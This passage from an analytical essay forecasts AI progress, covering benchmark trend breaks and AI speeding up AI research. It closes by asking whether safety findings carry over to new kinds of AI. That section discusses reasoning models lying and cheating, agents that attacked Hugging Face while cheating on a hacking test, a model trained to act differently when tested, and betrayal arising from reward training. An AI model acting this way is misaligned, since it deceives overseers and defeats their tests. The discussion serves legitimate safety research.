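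The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth in the preceding year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR judges overall that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

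METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues use that guess to arrive at 1.7. This step is much less certain than the first because the index measures how good the models are, and METR has to infer from other evidence how much AI contributed to the improvement.

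Readers can't check most of that other evidence. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of the removed material was open to several interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes it look like a sustained acceleration.

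Large-scale reinforcement learning is another possible explanation for why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then for anyone to credit them with the speedup. Each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic's could be the same effect a year later.

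METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably played a larger role than AI in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept progress fast since then. If nostalgebraist is right, the pace at Anthropic should level off at about twice the old rate, as OpenAI's did, but if METR is right, it should keep rising as the models improve. Another year of data would probably show which of them is right.

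Google DeepMind's account of its own work is also less dramatic. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (29 November).

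Both statements could be true. AI might do a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, in which case the index would rise steadily. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant work too recent for the October report. His remark includes no figure, though, so the report is better evidence about the size of the effect. Together, the two companies' records make it likely that AI now speeds up AI research somewhere, but a factor of 1.7 is one well-informed guess about one company.

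Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people drew from the assessment. He is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. He breaks the feedback loop into three links:

- Better AI supplies more research labour.
- More labour produces more total research effort, unless computing power for experiments runs short.
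- More research effort produces better AI.

METR's findings mainly strengthen the first link. On the second, Davidson thinks they rule out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent even a doubling of speed, but a shortage could still appear later. A million tireless researchers with a fixed number of chips might also find few new algorithms if many algorithms help only in very large training runs, which Davidson suggests is possible. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should revise the third link instead, because research effort must then be producing more progress than expected.

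### Do the models have ideas of their own?

A company can improve its language models twice as fast without getting any closer to a different kind of AI. The case for AI finding its own successor therefore needs evidence that models can come up with new ideas, and the best evidence comes from mathematics in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast made in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months, AI had proved so many theorems that the author thought the forecast had failed, though on closer inspection it was unclear whether it had.

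People contributed to each of the best-known results in a different way.

| Result | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture (May) | An internal OpenAI model found the disproof | Posed the question in 1946 and checked the answer |
| Navier–Stokes "blow-up" under an outside force (September) | About 10,000 OpenAI agents found a proof in 88 hours | Perhaps supplied the method, which is in dispute |
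| Exact exponent of matrix multiplication (October and November) | Found a faster method, then proved that no method has a lower exponent | Had worked on the problem for decades, and proved the faster method again independently |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Claude completed the proof | Levent Alpöge guided the approach for months |

*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) describes the Navier–Stokes dispute, which concerns who had the idea for the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human plan very quickly, which is a different ability from devising one.

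Matrix multiplication is the closest of the four to AI research, because the result includes a better algorithm. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the system's result went against a common expert belief. The Erdős result also went against a standing conjecture. Together, these results make it hard to argue that language models only rearrange familiar answers.

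Models seem less capable at more routine research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a habit that would make it hard for a researcher to learn from mistakes.

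Epoch AI studies trends in AI, so its tasks are a limited test of whether a model could invent a learning algorithm. It also couldn't test the stronger models inside AI companies, which have far more computing power to run them. The AI Futures Project's August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. Those tasks, like the mathematics, had answers that someone could verify. Epoch AI's research tasks, on which the models did badly, required judgement about what was worth saying. The most likely explanation is that the models can have good ideas when they have a clear way to tell which ideas are good.

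### Solving a problem or starting a field

The search for a new paradigm may lack such a clear signal of success. Mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely, and a checker can verify a proof of it, but nobody has stated the problem that a successor to language models would solve. Someone has to decide which weakness matters, think of a different way to learn, and persist while it does worse than the existing method, as Javed expects Oak Lab's method to do at first. An AI system instructed to raise benchmark scores would drop such an approach early.

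However, people can do some of this work in advance. Sutton has already named catastrophic forgetting as an obstacle, and a researcher can measure how much a network forgets. LeCun's supporters could ask for a training method that lowers RoboJEPA's error floor. Present systems could work on both problems because each has a clear test. Byrnes's missing algorithm is harder to assign to them because nobody knows which partial result would indicate progress.

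A defender of the argument can also reply that the system needn't be a good researcher. It could be clumsy, expensive, unreliable and useless for most other purposes, as long as it could find a better design. It would have to succeed only once, since the better design could then take over. Suppose one in 10,000 of the system's ideas is good. If a $100 experiment can show whether an idea is good, finding a good one costs about $1 million on average. If each test instead needs a training run on the scale of a human lifetime, at the $200,000 estimated earlier, the search costs about $2 billion. Large AI companies could afford either.

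In this example, a system with enough research taste to have one good idea in 100 would cut the more expensive search to $20 million. But the successor might need three such ideas, none of which helps without the other two, as Byrnes thinks may be true of the brain's algorithm. Only one combination in a million would then work, and testing a million combinations at full size would cost $200 billion. A system with little research taste could plausibly find a successor that is one idea away. If the successor needs several ideas and there is no sign of progress along the way, the system would need a kind of judgement that no model has yet shown.

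### What to measure

If language models develop their successor, the trend that matters most is their skill at AI research. General benchmark scores are a poor substitute for measuring that skill. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but Astra averaged 17 points less than Fable when Epoch AI graded their work by hand. A forecaster who followed only the index would have missed a large difference in research skill.

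METR's estimate calls for the same caution, because a 1.7-fold speed-up may not extend to the search for new paradigms. If it did, Lindy's law would imply a 49 per cent chance of a transformer-sized discovery within five years. If it applied only to improving language models, the chance would stay at 36 per cent, or fall if progress on those models kept researchers from looking elsewhere.

AI's research skill is also becoming hard to track from outside AI companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks cost more to build and to test on people, and Kokotajlo feared in December that METR would have almost given up measuring time horizons by 2027. The best remaining evidence is inside the companies, which have commercial reasons not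 to share it.

Researchers could avoid both company secrecy and the cost of very long tasks by training a model only on text from before 2017, giving it the computing power of that time and asking it to improve machine translation. Coming up with something like the transformer would be strong evidence that a language model can find a new approach. Failure would be weaker evidence that it can't, because there is less text from before 2017 to train on. In the companies' own work, the evidence to look for is a training method that an AI system proposed and had good reasons to keep pursuing, even though it did worse than the standard method at first, and that eventually did better. If progress stayed at double speed for several years while every important change of method still came from people, the models would be excellent assistants, but forecasters would have to go back to estimating how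 long people take to find new methods.

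## The 2024 shift to reasoning models and the signs of a break

The last large change of method came from people, when researchers were already measuring language models closely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. At about that time, progress on broad measures became roughly twice as fast. The measures still worked, but extending the earlier trend would have predicted far too little progress.

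### What developers changed

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, developers improved language models from 2019 to 2024 mainly by pre-training them on more text with more computing power. In 2022 researchers found that models do better on hard problems when prompted to write out their intermediate steps. Reasoning models learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

1. Developers give a pre-trained model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code with tests.
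2. The model writes many long attempts, each with its working.
3. The program marks each final answer right or wrong.
4. The training procedure makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so.

The finished model can also use more computing power on a difficult question by writing for longer before it answers. It is still a transformer trained on human text.

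Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cautions that several things changed within the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies spent more computing power on each answer. A trend line can't separate the effects of these changes.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR arrives at it. Software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks, typically about four times, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's figure. Each model then tries the tasks repeatedly, a program scores the results, and METR fits a curve for that model:

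log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are the constants that best fit the model's results. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 5 and β is 1, for example, the horizon is 32 minutes, and the model has a 27 per cent chance of success on a 64-minute task.

METR (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long a model can work by itself. The estimates are also imprecise. METR puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The longest tasks take people only about 30 hours, so the newest models are close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. The website Globaia gives a horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026 and notes that METR considers readings above 16 hours less reliable.

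Epoch AI fitted lines to the logarithm of the horizon and found that growth sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. METR's figures are consistent with this. The best horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, doubling every eight months. From o1-preview's 22 minutes in September 2024 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 in November 2025, it doubled every five months. But the horizon did not clearly jump with o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released six weeks later was a conventional model and has a higher estimate, though the intervals overlap.

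The tasks could also create a false break. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated difficulty from the data, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models went from 3 to 30 minutes in 2023 and 2024, when a small gain in ability would have made even a correctly estimated horizon rise sharply.

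METR's published figures are largely free of this problem, though by luck. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons after rescaling. So the speed-up in METR's series probably reflects a real change in ability at these tasks, even if the horizons in minutes are wrong for some earlier models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

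Most benchmarks last only a few years, or even months, before leading models score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to link old benchmarks to new ones. The idea is the same as comparing students who sat different exams, which is possible if enough of them sat more than one. Each model gets an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a, so that

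predicted score = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The procedure adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an arbitrary unit. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the difference between them. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where equal steps in the score are not necessarily equal steps in intelligence, and adds that people choose benchmarks partly in response to what models can do. A change in the slope of the index could therefore partly reflect how the scale is constructed.

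Epoch AI has measured the change in two ways. The intervals in brackets cover 90 per cent.

| Method | Data | Slope before | Slope after | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines that must meet | 17 record-setting models, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year (6 to 11) | 15.5 points a year (13 to 18) | 8 April 2024 (March 2023 to August 2024) |
| Separate lines for conventional and reasoning models | 23 record-setting models, March 2023 to June 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024, by definition |

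The first date, April 2024, is odd because it is five months before the first reasoning model, and even the end of the interval is too early. This is probably because the method forces its two lines to meet, so it can't show a jump and dates the change too early instead. In the second analysis, the line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the line for conventional models stood at 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. If we extend the steeper line backwards, it meets the other in February 2024.

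The line that Epoch AI fitted to conventional models reaches about 144 when extended to June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. A forecast that ignored the change would have been too low by 19 points, or three years of progress at the old rate.

### One line or two?

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because two lines with the same slope are just one line. A fair test has to charge for the extra flexibility. One common measure, the Akaike information criterion, is, up to a constant,

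AIC = n ln(RSS / n) + 2k

where n is the number of models, RSS the sum of their squared distances from the line, and k the number of constants in the fit. Lower is better. One line has two constants and two joined lines have four, so the second line must reduce the first term by more than 4 to be worth having. A stricter measure, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), replaces 2k with k ln n, which raises the charge to 5.7 for 17 models.

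In Epoch AI's first analysis, fitting two lines instead of one lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. These differences favour two lines by about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1, respectively. Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the data, and two lines scored better on AIC in 90 per cent of them and on BIC in about 80 per cent.

This is good evidence of a speed-up but weaker evidence of a sudden one. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and kept the best, which gives the two-line model an advantage that the usual penalty for one extra parameter doesn't fully correct for. It also didn't compare that model with a smooth exponential curve. In its discussion of the index's method, Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint suggests.

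Its April 2026 report used a harder test, in which each curve had to predict the results of models that were not used to fit it. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked their predictions for the following six months, then added the next model and repeated this. On the index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to conventional and reasoning models, with a one-off jump at the switch to reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure.

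A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. Still, Epoch AI points out that the three measures that showed a speed-up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The shift to reasoning models may have helped much less with other kinds of work.

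### Was Claude Fable 5.2 a break?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, as Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, reports. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave it a record 174 on the index, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 67 days earlier. At 14 points a year, the expected rise was

14 × 67 / 365 ≈ 2.6 points

so the actual rise of 5 was almost twice as large. The dates can't explain this, since moving one of them by a week changes the expected rise by less than 0.3 points.

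Errors in the scores might explain the 2.4 points that the trend does not. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in September, and the later figure of 169 presumably reflects new benchmark results, since Epoch AI re-estimates the index as data come in. That 3-point revision is larger than the unexplained 2.4 points. Other recent record-setting models have 90 per cent intervals of about 3 points either way. If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by √(3² + 3²), or about 4 points, so a measured rise of 5 is compatible with a true rise of 2.6. The errors are probably not fully independent, because the models are scored on many of the same tests, so the uncertainty may be smaller.

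It is better to compare Fable 5.2 with the whole trend than with the previous record. Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 168 in early November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, and about one record in twenty should score that high by chance. The line uses data from 1 September. If later revisions raised other recent models' scores as they seem to have raised Astra's, the updated line would be higher and Fable 5.2 less unusual.

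Only later models can settle the matter, and a short calculation shows how many. The uncertainty in a slope depends on the scatter s of the models around the line, the time d between them and their number m:

standard error = s / (d × √(m(m² − 1) / 12))

Since September 2024, record-setting reasoning models have scored about 1.2 points off Epoch AI's line, and a new record has come every 53 days on average. The table uses twice the standard error as a rough margin.

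| Records on the new line | Time from first to last | Margin, in points a year | Smallest change in slope that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | ±23 | None of interest |
| 3 | 3 to 4 months | ±12 | A doubling, barely |
| 4 | 5 months | ±7 | A doubling |
| 5 | 7 months | ±5 | A rise of one half |
| 7 | 10 months | ±3 | A rise of one quarter |

Astra and Fable 5.2 are only two records. They imply a rate of 27 points a year, plus or minus 18, a range that easily includes 14. If Fable 5.2 is the start of a trend twice as steep, three more records should make that clear by about April 2027.

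Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that Anthropic had found a new paradigm. More computing power, better training data or AI's growing role in research could also cause one. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same as Fable 5.2 on the index, and if one company had made a secret discovery, it would more likely have led alone for a while.

### A curve that levelled off too soon

People can just as easily see a slowdown that isn't there. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so by their account the slowdown had already begun.

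A curve of this shape reaches half its final height at its steepest point. The best horizons in June 2025 were about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of little more than three hours. By the time the paper appeared in February, METR had already estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released after the analysis exceeded the curve as well. The 17 hours reported for April are about five times that ceiling.

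The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes, so a few recent models dominated the result. A prediction that is 10 per cent off for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about 260 to the sum of squared errors, whereas a prediction that doubles GPT-4's 5 minutes adds less than 30. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. A handful of recent points can't show whether progress has briefly fallen below an exponential trend or started to plateau.

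Ge and colleagues did not claim to have a firm forecast, and conceded that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their second model, which is more useful, multiplies two S-curves, one for conventional training and one for reasoning. The first was steepest in November 2024, and the second was due to be steepest in June 2026. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing quickly as long as new ones arrive, then levels off after the last. A fairly smooth trend can therefore be made up of several such shifts. If the model's dates were right, progress should have been slowing noticeably by the autumn of 2026, but the November scores show no sign of a slowdown.

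### How much the transformer was worth

The 2024 shift changed how developers train and use a transformer. The previous large change replaced the network itself, so it gives an idea of how much a new architecture can save. Before 2017, the standard design for language was the recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones and can process a whole passage at once during training.

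Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and modern transformers at several sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformers to reduce the prediction error to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. At the amounts of computing power developers were using in 2017, switching to transformers improved efficiency about 77-fold. The gain from later improvements to the transformer's design, by contrast, was about the same at every scale.

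*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses a different method and gets a smaller estimate. It analyzes 230 published models, 103 of them transformers, and estimates the gain from the transformer at about sevenfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a fifth of the total improvement from algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. The paper adds that this may be too low, because the transformer also made it worthwhile to use much more computing power.

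For comparison, Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold gain is worth 14 months of growth and a 77-fold gain about two years and seven months. Epoch AI also looked for a jump or a change of slope in the compute trend for AI models generally, and found none that clearly fitted better than steady exponential growth. So the architecture saved developers between one and three years of compute growth without clearly breaking the compute trend.

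The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so researchers testing a rival need to train both at several sizes and see whether the gap widens.

### Signs to watch for

A forecaster can look for six signs and ask which of three explanations each would favour.

| Sign | The trend continues | An absorbed shift | A paradigm break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores jump with no added computing power | Jumps stay within the usual scatter | A jump worth months of progress, in models built on existing ones | A jump worth several years, in a system that shares little with existing models |
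| A given skill needs much less data | The amount falls gradually | It falls sharply for some skills, after the usual pre-training | It falls a hundredfold or more for most skills, without that pre-training |
| The return to scale changes | Results stay on the known curve | Developers find an additional way to use computing power | A new kind of system has a steeper curve and overtakes language models |
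| A general system does well with no text training | None comes close | It becomes a component of products that contain a language model | It matches language models on its own |
| The method comes from outside the leading companies | Outsiders remain behind | Leading companies copy it within months | Leading companies can't easily adopt it |
| Language models stop improving while spending rises | Gains continue | Gains stop under the old recipe and resume under the new one | Gains stop, and a different kind of system keeps improving |

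The 2024 shift belongs mostly in the third column. The best evidence on the first sign comes from two models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It released V3, a conventional model, in December 2024, and 25 days later it released R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took only 18 per cent more training compute than V3. Yet R1 scored 139.7 on the index and V3 scored 133.1, a gap of about a year's progress for conventional models. Some of the gain came from the computing power R1 uses when it answers, which the training figure doesn't include.

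Reasoning also gave developers a second way to use computing power, as in the third row. The method spread quickly, with DeepSeek's model coming only four months after OpenAI's first. But reasoning models still needed all the usual training text, and no general system did well without it. Conventional models also kept improving at about 6 points a year until early 2025, so the old method was still working when the new one arrived.

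Some of these signs would be stronger evidence of a break than others. An idea from outside the leading companies would be weak evidence by itself, because they could still use it in their next product. A jump would also have to be very large to count as a break, since the industry absorbed even the transformer. A strong general system that was not trained on text would be much stronger evidence, because present trends give us no reason to expect one. However, such a system might appear late, and if Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, only shortly before superintelligence.

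The last sign could come much earlier, but it is only half of a break. If language models stopped improving for two years while spending kept rising, a forecaster should lower p, the chance that the present approach suffices, but the stall wouldn't show that a successor was close. It would also have to appear on tasks that models can still fail. METR's horizon can no longer show a stall reliably, because its tasks are nearly too easy for the best models, and a flat line could simply mean that METR had run out of harder tasks.

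## Whether safety findings carry over to a different kind of AI

After a paradigm break, forecasters could start a new trend line within months, but people who feel reassured by how today's models behave might have to give up that reassurance altogether. AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis argued in December 2023 that such reassurance was never worth much, in the essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.) He was right that some of the reassuring findings depend on how developers train language models. But researchers could repeat many of their experiments on a different kind of AI, and some of the worrying findings would probably carry over.

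### Ruthenis's argument

Ruthenis accepted the evidence that language models were safe, but he didn't find it comforting.

1. People are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has observed. They can form a plan, hide it and pursue it for years, and they often fight over small differences in values. An AI that did the same, only better, could wipe them out.
2. Studies of language models suggest that they don't plot like this. Ruthenis thought developers could make them 1,000 times larger without creating one that would.
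3. General intelligence requires the ability to plan in this way. The evidence therefore shows that language models are not on the way to AGI, and says nothing about whether AGI would be safe.
4. Companies want AGI, so they will look for a way round the limit. When they find one, they will also remove what made the models safe.

He worried that nobody would notice. A researcher might correctly conclude that models trained in the present way are safe, and later make a small change to fix some weakness. The researcher might still think of the result as a language model and never check whether the old conclusion depended on the part that changed.

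The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Ruthenis did little to prove. One commenter objected that people are a good guide to future AI only if the same mechanism produces the behaviour in both. Another imagined scientists who fear an alien invasion, catch an animal from the aliens' planet and train it to summarise novels harmlessly. The commenter argued that this would surely be somewhat reassuring. Ruthenis replied that a tribe learns nothing about a neighbouring civilisation's intentions by adopting one of its stray puppies. Neither comparison establishes whether language models are related to AGI in the way that matters.

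Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made two more specific objections. First, AI no smarter than people could still transform the world, for instance by automating all research, so evidence about such systems matters even if superintelligence works differently. Second, a language model might become that capable while still being unable to scheme elaborately within one forward pass, the single run through the network that produces each token. It would then have to write its scheme down, where people could read it. Greenblatt thought there was about a 15 per cent chance that AI would automate research while a single pass was still too weak for elaborate scheming.

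Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be accurate and that he might have wanted a catchy one. He agreed that current systems provide some evidence about how rewards and training procedures shape behaviour. He still held that a forward pass may lack the main processes of an AGI's thinking, so an AGI may not share its limits. That claim is much easier to defend than the title's "nearly no data".

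Ruthenis's predictions have had mixed success. He wrote that language models would not do "anything really interesting", such as inventing new fields of science by themselves. The Riemann proof and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication are interesting, but a mathematician guided the first, and no model has founded a field. He also guessed that making language models generally intelligent by having them reason at length would cost too much, so a new architecture would get there first. Reasoning at length has since improved language models much more than he seems to have expected.

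If ability and danger have the same limit, this progress should have made the models more dangerous, and there is some sign that it did. Tim Hua, who researches alignment, reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. That is more purposeful than anything Ruthenis expected of a language model, though it is not a plot to seize power. Ruthenis's supporters could say that the 2024 shift to reinforcement learning was the small change he had warned about. A critic could reply that the models became far more capable and still mostly do as people ask. In either case, we can't assume that findings about the chatbots of 2023 hold for the agents of 2026, though people call both language models.

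### Good behaviour by imitation

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes offers the mechanism that Ruthenis's argument lacks. He argues that a language model's skilful actions are mainly what a person would do in a similar situation, because it learned by imitation, while an agent trained from scratch by reward acts skilfully to get whatever its past rewards have trained it to pursue.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a man queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn what happens to people in the queue, but would join it only if the observer already wanted ice cream. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to treat people's behaviour the same way, as information to use. A language model, by contrast, also learns to imitate the behaviour. Kindness in human writing does not usually conceal an intent to betray, so a model that imitates it is probably not concealing one either.

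He then considers what later training does to this inheritance. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate his argument.

| Stage | Reliably nice | Nice until betrayal pays | Unhelpful or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 60% | 3% | 37% |
| Training on people's judgements | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Reward for results, if it doubles the odds of betrayal | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| The same after four doublings | 56% | 44% | 0% |

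Training on people's judgements removes the unhelpful behaviour, but the ratio between the other two kinds stays at 20 to 1 because judges can't tell them apart. Rewarding results favours whatever succeeds, which Byrnes thinks includes ruthlessness. He cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. But the later rows depend on his assumption that ruthlessness keeps being rewarded during training. He admits that some early training tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating, and that fixing them would help, but he doesn't know whether developers could entirely stop the drift towards ruthlessness.

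Brain-like AI would not inherit this kindness, so its developers would have to write a reward function, the code that calculates its rewards, that made kindness rewarding for its own sake. Byrnes guesses that people's social instincts amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of such code, but nobody knows what those lines are. LeCun's claim that his systems would be safe by design has a similar gap, because someone would have to write the penalty for harm.

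Byrnes extended the argument to language models in early 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). If the models keep getting their abilities from imitation, he expects a different kind of AI to reach superintelligence. If developers take the models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks they will do so by having them choose actions for their results. He expects ruthlessness in either case, unless someone finds a new way to prevent it. He repeated this view in June 2026 in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*.

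A commenter on the earlier essay pointed out that a model could start from imitation and keep human-like aims as it learned to pursue results. People plan for results without usually being ruthless. Byrnes replied that the influence of pre-training would fade over a long period of independent learning. The agents of 2026 suggest that this influence can survive a good deal of reinforcement learning, but they have not worked independently for anything like the centuries he has in mind.

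Some optimists also attribute the reassuring findings to the use of language models. *How hard a problem is alignment* gives the properties of language models, along with progress in aligning them, as the main reason for a lower estimate of the risk. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* lists several of these properties. Language models can talk, and they absorb human knowledge and values, long before they are capable of taking over. They also need a lot of computing power, which slows their development. Sutton's agent would learn from its own experience instead of human text, and Byrnes's would not need a lot of computing power either. Optimists and pessimists should agree that most of the present reassurance would not carry over to these two successors.

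### Repeating the tests

Hua argued in a 2026 Alignment Forum post that research methods can remain useful even if the results they produced don't carry over to a new kind of AI. The post asks whether alignment research on language models would still help if the first AI able to take over were something else. He assumes that the successor is at least as capable as present models but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things. His argument therefore doesn't cover a leap from obscurity to superintelligence like the one Byrnes forecasts, which might leave no time to repeat the research on the new AI.

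Behavioural tests are the easiest to reuse because researchers don't need to know how the system works inside. They give it a situation and record what it does, for example whether it deceives someone or behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching. Hua thinks even the software could stay the same, including Petri, a tool in which AI agents probe a model for bad behaviour.

That is true if the successor accepts the same inputs. An agent that runs a company could take most of the tests, but a robot that plans from photographs could not answer written questions, so researchers would have to act out or simulate the situations.

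It is harder to know what a score would mean. Hua warns that a test which reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about another system. Such tests are imperfect even for language models. In one of his projects, a measure of models' values only sometimes predicted their behaviour, and that was in situations unrelated to safety. In another, he helped train a model to recognise when it was being tested and write code differently during tests. A new kind of AI that recognised tests more easily could pass them all and still misbehave afterwards.

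### Do different networks learn similar things?

Interpretability researchers often break a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time, and work out what each one stands for from the inputs that activate it. Hua expects this to work on other kinds of AI, because any general system will need only a little of its knowledge for a given task. He is less sure about methods that steer a model by altering its activity directly.

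His most ambitious idea is to translate a successor's internal activity into a language model's concepts, and from there into English. This requires the two systems to represent the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they might, in what they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis that, as networks improve, their representations converge on a single structure that reflects the world itself, whatever their design and whether they learn from text or images.

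*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis was an artefact of network size. Measures that compare two networks' entire arrangement of items give wider networks higher scores, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to have a close match by chance.

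To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded, measured the similarity again many times, and counted only what exceeded these chance scores. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. But networks trained on text and on images still agreed about which items are close neighbours. The expected overlap by chance is

k / (n − 1)

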